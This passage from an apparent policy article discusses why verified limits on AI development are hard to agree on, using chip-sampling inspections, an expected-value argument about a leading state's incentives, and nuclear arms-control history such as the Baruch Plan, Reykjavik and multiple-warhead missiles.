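|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a large secret training project, which needs thousands of chips, but poor at preventing theft, because someone trying to copy a powerful model out of the system might need to tamper with only one device. Aarne and Petrie also rely on other safeguards, including intelligence agencies, much as states do with nuclear technology. The physical enclosure may be the hardest part, because engineers cannot prove that it is secure the way they can with some software.

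### Why a leading state might refuse

Even a perfect inspection system would not persuade a government that expects to win the race. After the September summit, CBS News quoted Trump as saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He said the United States led China by a year or more.

Suppose a leading state would gain 10 units by keeping its lead and lose 8 if its rival caught up and both kept racing, while a verified limit would give it 0. If it thinks it has a 70% chance of staying ahead, racing has an expected value of 4.6 units, so it refuses the limit. If it thinks the chance is 40%, the expected value is −0.8 and it accepts. The break-even point is about 44%. A state that overestimates its chance of staying ahead could therefore reject an agreement that would benefit it.

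A state that is behind may also refuse a limit that would keep it behind. In 1946 the United States offered to place nuclear technology under international control through the Baruch Plan. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other. China now uses a similar argument against three-way nuclear talks. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

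A leader could offer to share a protective technology instead of limiting it, but the offer has to be believable. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts how talks on deep nuclear cuts at Reykjavik in 1986 broke down over Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Reagan had offered to share the shield, but Mikhail Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share its dairy equipment.

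A leading state might change its mind if its lead shrank, or if a frightening accident made the race look more dangerous than losing it. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow had agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Domestic politics can matter too. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

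A state that is ahead might also remember what happened with missiles that carry multiple warheads. Around 1970 the United States led by several years, and a ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to monitor. American negotiators proposed a ban but required on-site inspections of a kind the Soviet Union had always refused, and the United States began deploying the missiles. Within a few years the Soviet Union was putting multiple warheads on larger missiles, and American officials began to fear for their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had been Richard Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

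Space-based interceptors are at a similar stage now. The United States plans to begin flight tests in 2027. Rivals could watch those tests from the ground, so a limit agreed before they begin would not require anyone to inspect an AI system.
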